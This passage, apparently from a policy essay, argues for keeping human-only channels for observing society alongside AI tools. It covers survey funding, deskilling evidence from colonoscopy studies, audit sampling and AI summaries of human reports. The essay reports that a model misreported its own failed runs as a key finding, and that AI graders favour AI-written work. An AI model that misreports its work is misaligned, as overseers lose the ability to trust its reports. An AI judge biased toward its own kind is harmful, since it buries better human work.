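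A court ruling could also come too late. Waldman (2026), in *A judge said the Trump administration can’t dismantle a weather research center*, describes a case the administration lost, though the damage may already have been done.

The directorate supports two of the surveys that matter most for observing power. APSA's *Statement on the Proposed Elimination of the Social, Behavioral, and Economic Sciences* (2026) names the American National Election Studies, which includes a long-running question about having a say in government, and the General Social Survey. The election study conducts its main survey in presidential election years. If it missed 2028, it would have no data from its main survey between 2024 and 2032, and nobody could collect the missing answers afterwards.

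Another part of the NSF might take over the grants for both surveys, but the budget request includes a promise to continue only those that "align with administration priorities". A private foundation could also fund the surveys. At $500 to $2,000 an interview, a face-to-face survey of 3,000 people costs $1.5 million to $6 million, less than 0.1 per cent of the NSF's present budget. A foundation would find it harder to promise funding for another seventy years.

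### Losing a skill by not using it

Rhea Eskew, a psychologist at Northeastern University, told McMurray that he had mostly shut down his laboratory when his grant ended in July. He laid off his technician and most of his student assistants. If funding returns in 2028, the laboratory will have to train new people. A survey organisation that dismissed its interviewers would also have to train new ones.

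People may also lose a skill while still in the job, if AI does the difficult part. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can now mark suspicious spots on the screen.

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about 21 per cent in relative terms.

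Nobody assigned patients at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, for example if doctors used AI for the patients they thought most at risk.

A newer study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before they had AI and in 27.2 per cent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while they had AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3 per cent, but they were seeing somewhat different patients, and the adjusted figures show no lasting change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a third study, by Okumura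 and colleagues, calls that study's result reassuring.

The Norwegian results seem to rule out a loss as large as the central Polish estimate among doctors like those studied in Norway. In Poland the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31 per cent. Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, the 95 per cent range for the change in odds after AI runs from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher. But the Polish range includes smaller losses that the Norwegian study could have missed, and the two studies counted different things. Most of the Norwegian doctors used AI for about 100 procedures each, too few to show what happens after ten years. Mori is an author of both studies, so rivalry between research groups probably doesn't explain the difference.

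There is no comparable evidence for survey coders, reporters and ethnographers, but a loss as large as the Polish one would matter. In the earlier example, an AI tool missed 20 per cent of shifts, a human channel missed 50 per cent for unrelated reasons, and 10 per cent were missed by both. If the people lost a fifth of their ability to detect shifts, they would miss 60 per cent, and the share missed by both would rise to 12 per cent, no better than with the second AI tool in that example.

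Regular practice takes little time by comparison. If software coded the jobs of the roughly 50,000 employed people in each month's household survey, clerks could still code a random 5 per cent without seeing its answers. At three minutes each, those 2,500 descriptions would take 125 hours, less than a month's work for one person. Dividing them among ten clerks would keep all ten in practice, and comparing their codes with the software's would also measure its errors.

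### Checking a growing number of AI-produced accounts

For human checkers, the number of separate collections of AI output matters more than the size of each one. As with ballots, a bigger collection does not need a bigger sample. But a clean result for one insurer's files cannot be applied to a study of court rulings that used a different model.

The budget above pays for 20 hand checks a year. If companies and agencies publish 2,000 AI-produced accounts of society in that time, checkers can test 1 per cent of them. If they choose 20 at random and find two with wrong conclusions, the best estimate of the error rate for all 2,000 is 10 per cent, but the plausible range is about 1 to 32 per cent. A publisher that cut corners on one account would have a 1 per cent chance of being caught, so the penalty would have to be more than a hundred times the gain to deter it. Checkers could do better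 by choosing the accounts that influence the most people, but they would then need a separate random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

The speed of AI development is harder to deal with. On 26 October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published tests of how well Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did its staff's work. By late November Anthropic and OpenAI had both released successors, and Epoch had published new results. An ethnographer who takes 20 months would report on tools that people had stopped using long before. Her findings about who controls the work may last longer than those about the software, because a company that gives its model the final decision will not necessarily reverse that when it buys a newer model.

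### Human reports read through AI summaries

A report that people produced without AI may still reach its readers through an AI assistant's summary. Suppose an ethnographer writes that claims officers stopped overruling the model because disagreeing took time. An assistant could reduce this to "officers retain the final say", which correctly states the company's rule but omits the ethnographer's finding.

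The EBU's figures give a rough idea of the scale. It found significant problems in 45 per cent of assistants' answers about the news. If every such problem hid the main finding, which is certainly too pessimistic, and a share s of readers relied on assistants, the share who missed the finding would be:

share who miss it = 0.45 × s

Now, 7 per cent of online news consumers use assistants for news, and at that level only about 3 per cent of all online news consumers would miss it. If use rose to 80 per cent, 36 per cent would miss it. The problem is therefore small now but could become large unless the summaries improve as quickly as people adopt them.

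Few readers will check an AI summary against its sources. In March 2025 Pew Research Center tracked the web browsing of 900 American adults. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits when Google showed an AI summary, and in 15 per cent when it showed none. They clicked on a source within the summary in only 1 per cent of the visits where one appeared. Some probably wanted only a simple fact and had no reason to read further.

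A summary may also repeat errors from the account that the human report contradicts. If a model has classified officers as the decision-makers in a million claim files, it may well describe them that way when it summarises the ethnographer's report. The two channels would then no longer be separate, even though humans did all the work before the summary.

Ethnographers and reporters can reduce this risk by stating the finding in one plain sentence at the top and by sending the full text directly to people who can act on it, such as judges, regulators and union officials. They can also check which findings the assistants tend to leave out by comparing AI answers with human reports. If two people each spent ten minutes on every answer, comparing 250 answers with 50 reports would take 83 hours in total and cost about $5,000.

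### When AI judges human work

Search engines and assistants also determine which reports people see. If AI systems undervalue human work, people may never see a good human-written report, even in summary.

Epoch's tests show that leading models can misinterpret the results of their own experiments. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the two leading models met 65 per cent of the standards that Epoch applies to its employees. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

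Mistakes that look like findings are dangerous in an AI-produced account of society. For example, a survey program might fail to record the answers of people who spoke too slowly, then report that many of them had no opinion.

The November tests in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covered six models, including the successors of both. None met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Epoch's staff set the standard and did the grading, so they may have favoured work that resembles their own, but that is unlikely to explain the 22 per cent of runs that failed.

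AI judges can also be biased towards their own work, and better models may not solve this. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability does not reduce this bias and can increase it.

A moderate bias towards AI reports is enough to change what people read. Suppose an assistant chooses between a human report and an AI report on each of 100 questions, and the human report is better on 60. If the assistant recognises every better AI report but only 60 per cent of the better human ones, it will choose the human report 36 times. Publishers would lose readers and might conclude that human reporting was not worth paying for. People could measure the bias before that happened by comparing a random sample of these pairs without knowing which reports were written by AI.

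### When a human report contradicts the AI account

Suppose an AI tool correctly answers 95 of 100 yes-or-no questions about society, a slower human channel correctly answers 80, and their errors are unrelated. They would disagree on 23 questions, and the tool would be right on 19 of those, so it would be the better bet in any single disagreement. But the human channel is there to catch the other four, and a rule of always believing the more accurate source would miss them.

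The first step is to find out whether the two accounts really conflict. The ethnographer may describe last year's practice and the AI tool this year's. They may also define a decision differently, or cover different firms, as the payroll records and the government survey did in the dispute over young workers.

If they do conflict, the question is how far the human report should change people's minds. Let p be the chance that a channel misses a real shift and f the chance that it reports one that did not happen. When the AI tool reports no shift and the human channel reports one, the odds that the shift is real are:

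odds after = odds before × p(AI)/(1 − f(AI)) × (1 − p(human))/f(human)

Suppose the initial chance of a shift is 10 per cent. The AI tool misses 20 per cent of shifts and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of cases where there is no shift. The human channel misses 50 per cent and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent, and its errors are independent of the tool's. If the AI tool reports no shift, the chance of a real one falls to 2.3 per cent. If the human channel then reports a shift, the chance rises to 10.5 per cent.

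So the AI tool is still probably right, but the human report has more than quadrupled the estimated probability of a shift. That may justify spending $140,000 on a second ethnography, though it isn't enough to accuse the insurer of anything. If 5,000 claimants are affected and the study would settle whether a shift occurred, it is worth the money when it could prevent more than about $270 of harm per claimant.

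The answer depends heavily on what the human channel has found. An interview with one unhappy officer could easily mislead, but an internal memo with instructions for officers not to overrule the model would seldom exist if the model had no such power. If such evidence appears falsely only 1 per cent of the time, the chance of a real shift becomes 54 per cent, even though the AI tool is still more accurate on average. People can read the memo themselves, so they don't have to choose between the two sources by reputation.

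The AI tool's average accuracy may be the wrong figure for judging what it reports about new shifts in power, because its developers can measure accuracy only on questions whose answers somebody already knows. A public record of every disagreement and how it ended would show how far to trust each channel on new shifts. The record would take years to build, because even ten ethnographies a year would produce only a few disagreements.

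### Three policies

**A strict ban** would keep AI out of some channels. Its main advantage is that nobody has to predict where AI will go wrong. It also keeps people in practice and is easy to explain to a sceptical public. As the newspaper cases show, a ban is hard to enforce when people work alone, but it is quite practical at a ballot-checking table or on a doorstep, where others can see what everyone is doing.

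A ban can also make the data worse. The software that codes American workplace injuries makes fewer errors than the human process did, and a transcription tool may transcribe some speakers more accurately than a court reporter does. Many ordinary research programs now contain AI, so a complete ban would require offices to give up tools they have used for years.

In the weak form of a non-AI channel, humans make the original records and AI analyzes them. This protects the records, which nobody can recreate, and still allows fast analysis.

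How much automation saves depends on the channel. Coding a job description by hand takes about three minutes and costs $3, which is 2 per cent of the price of a household interview, so there is little financial reason to automate it. In an ethnography, coding, analysis and writing take about two-fifths of the time or slightly more, so automating them could save a substantial amount. But even if the original records are archived, everyone may use the AI's version instead of consulting them. The policy therefore needs a budget for redoing some of the work by hand every year, even if no one has complained.

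**AI throughout, with random human audits,** is the cheapest way to observe many people. The $1.4 million for ten ethnographies could instead pay for AI interviews with 28,000 workers recruited by post, at $50 each. That many interviews could show how common a practice is, which ten sites can't. The audits would also measure the AI's errors, which is rarely done for human channels. Supporters can add that AI tools improve every few months, while interviews by humans cost more each year and fewer people respond to them.

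This argument is probably right for large collections of existing documents, but it is weaker for new evidence. An audit can check how the AI interpreted a worker's answer, but not what she would have told a person, or what she would have said if someone had watched her work and asked about it. Auditors also need skills that a fully automated system would no longer teach. And the tool's supplier may have an interest in the result, a problem that Argentina's statistics had without any AI.

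Better AI tools don't remove the value of a human channel either, provided the tools' errors remain unrelated to the channel's. A human channel that catches half of all shifts will also catch half of those the tool misses, however good the tool becomes. It will add fewer catches as the tool improves, so at some point the money would do more good elsewhere. But developers already spend so heavily on improving AI in general that another $9 million would hardly affect it, while the same sum would make a large difference to a handful of surveys and ethnographies. The comparison is closer for AI tools built specifically to measure power, since few companies have a commercial reason to pay for those.

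The government can also use different policies for different channels. In the budget above, a ban makes sense for the face-to-face interviews and the field notes, AI analysis for the court complaints, and audits for collections too large to read. If the survey randomly assigned some people to AI interviewers and their answers matched everyone else's for several years, the government could then move most of the $2 million to other channels. Returning to human interviewers would be much harder, because they would have found other jobs.
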